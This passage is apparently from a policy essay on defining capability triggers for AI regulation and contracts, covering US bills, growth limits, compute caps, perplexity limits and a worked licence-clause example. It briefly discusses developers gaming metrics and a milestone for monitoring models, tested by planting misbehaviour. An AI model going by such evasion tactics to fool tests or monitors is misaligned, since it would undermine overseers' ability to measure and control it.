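Two of them rely on events that are easy to observe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is triggered by the release of an advanced model, which would need the government's prior approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it grew out of the central part of a longer discussion draft published in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, and to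 report accidents. An official can check revenue, deployments and accidents, but blocking a model requires someone to judge how dangerous it is. Under both bills, independent organisations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go further. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Hashim and colleagues regard it as the strongest of the three and the first to deal directly with AI that helps build its own successors.

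Michell's objection to IQ scores applies to a limit on growth because such a limit requires equal steps on the scale to mean equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, then 110 a year later, and 121 the year after that. Progress is speeding up if we subtract the scores (10 points, then 11), but steady if we calculate percentage increases (10 per cent both times). Both methods rank the three models identically, and we can't tell from the models which method a regulator should use.

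Even with an agreed scale, the rate depends on where the measuring starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic tracked its models on a version of one capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. Under a limit of 30 points a year, Anthropic would have complied on the first assumption, but its growth would have been more than twice the limit on the second. The result also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined. The pandemic bonds also had a growth condition, but everyone agreed on how to count the cases it was based on.

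A regulator could limit what goes into AI research instead of measuring capability. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record how they use all their computing power and cap the share spent on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and more than half of the total goes to serving customers. They believe that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

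The difficulty then becomes defining research that makes models more capable. A company could relabel an experiment as safety work, and some experiments are both safety and capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will sort every case correctly. They prefer one that counts too much to one that counts too little, and want it to be simple enough that reasonable experts would usually agree on how to apply it. This is sensible for a rule that companies may try to evade. Defining this research is also easier than defining AGI, because an auditor can look at what each computer was doing.

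SAFE's other weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months.

### Perplexity as a limit

Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits on superintelligence also needs a general measure. They took theirs from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token on average. He suggested limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring what their models do. He expected new abilities to appear as log-perplexity fell to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

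Perplexity is quick to calculate and doesn't top out as exam scores do, but it depends on how a laboratory divides text into tokens. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 91 units. One laboratory splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports 0.70 per token, while the other splits it into 160 and reports 0.57. If a score below 0.68 crosses the limit, only the second model has crossed it, although the two are equally good. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI's staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right, since laboratories could measure surprise per character, but a limit would have to specify this.

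The other objection is harder to meet. Developers calculate perplexity after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. Kaplan points out that it therefore ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over much of that period, OpenAI's models more than doubled their total on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain score. A trigger based on a perplexity limit would have registered almost none of that progress.

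Perplexity also doesn't compare a model with people, although OpenAI describes the aim as limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. Models therefore surpassed people on this measure years ago, when they could do very little of the work people do.

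A developer could also cheat by making a model's perplexity look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks this would be easy to do while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures are even easier to game. Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures despite their faults because they help compare successive models from one laboratory. That is a good reason to track perplexity, but it only weakly supports making duties depend on it.

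Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This may be the more promising half of the proposal. A tester can plant misbehaviour and check whether a monitoring tool catches it, which is a narrower question than how intelligent a model is.

### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose Birch develops AI models and Alder, a cloud company, has a licence to sell them. They agree that the licence should end when Birch builds AGI, which both understand loosely as a system that can do most paid work as well as people. Their lawyers prepare three drafts of the clause.

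1. The licence ends when a panel finds, by majority vote and within 90 days of a request, that a Birch system matches the median qualified worker at most paid work. Each company names two members, and an arbitration body names the fifth.
2. The licence ends when an independent auditor certifies that Birch made more than $100 billion in operating profit over four consecutive quarters.
3. The licence ends when a named testing laboratory reports that a Birch system has completed at least 80 per cent of 500 unpublished projects to the client's satisfaction. The laboratory draws the projects at random from real jobs in a fixed list of office occupations.

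Birch then releases a model called Larch. It matches the median worker at 620 of 1,000 kinds of paid task, but those tasks account for only 44 per cent of wages, because Larch cannot nurse patients or mend roofs. Two competitors sell models that are nearly as good, so prices are low.

| Draft | Evidence about Larch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 62 per cent of tasks, 44 per cent of wages | Depends on the fifth member |
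| Profit | $21 billion in four quarters | The licence continues |
| Capability test | 415 of 500 projects, or 83 per cent | The licence ends |

Under the first draft, Birch's two members count tasks and Alder's two count wages. Both approaches are reasonable, so the fifth member breaks the tie. The companies have spent 90 days and a good deal of money on a decision that depends on how one person interprets "most".

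The profit draft produces a clear result, but one that has little to do with Larch. Two years later both competitors leave the market, Birch raises its prices, and its annual profit reaches $104 billion. The licence ends, although the model is the same as when the trigger had not been met.

The test also gives a quick answer, but Alder will notice the margin of error. With 500 projects, the 95 per cent interval around Larch's score of 83 per cent runs from about 79.7 to 86.3. Larch passes because the draft refers only to the reported score. It would have failed if the lawyers had required the whole interval to lie above 80. Birch could also have trained Larch heavily on the listed occupations, in which case the score would exaggerate how well Larch does other work.

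The lawyers could combine the three drafts. A score of 80 per cent would create a presumption that the licence ends, much as 10²⁵ operations create a presumption under the EU's law. Alder would have 60 days to prove otherwise to the panel, and the licence would end in any case on 31 December 2034. This is better than any one draft because most models would never reach the panel and the date limits the harm a wrong verdict can do.

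Larch would still reach it, and Alder would still argue that 44 per cent of wages is not most paid work. To prevent that argument, the lawyers must specify whether "most" refers to tasks or to wages. They could have done so easily when the companies signed, since neither company knew then which answer it would want.
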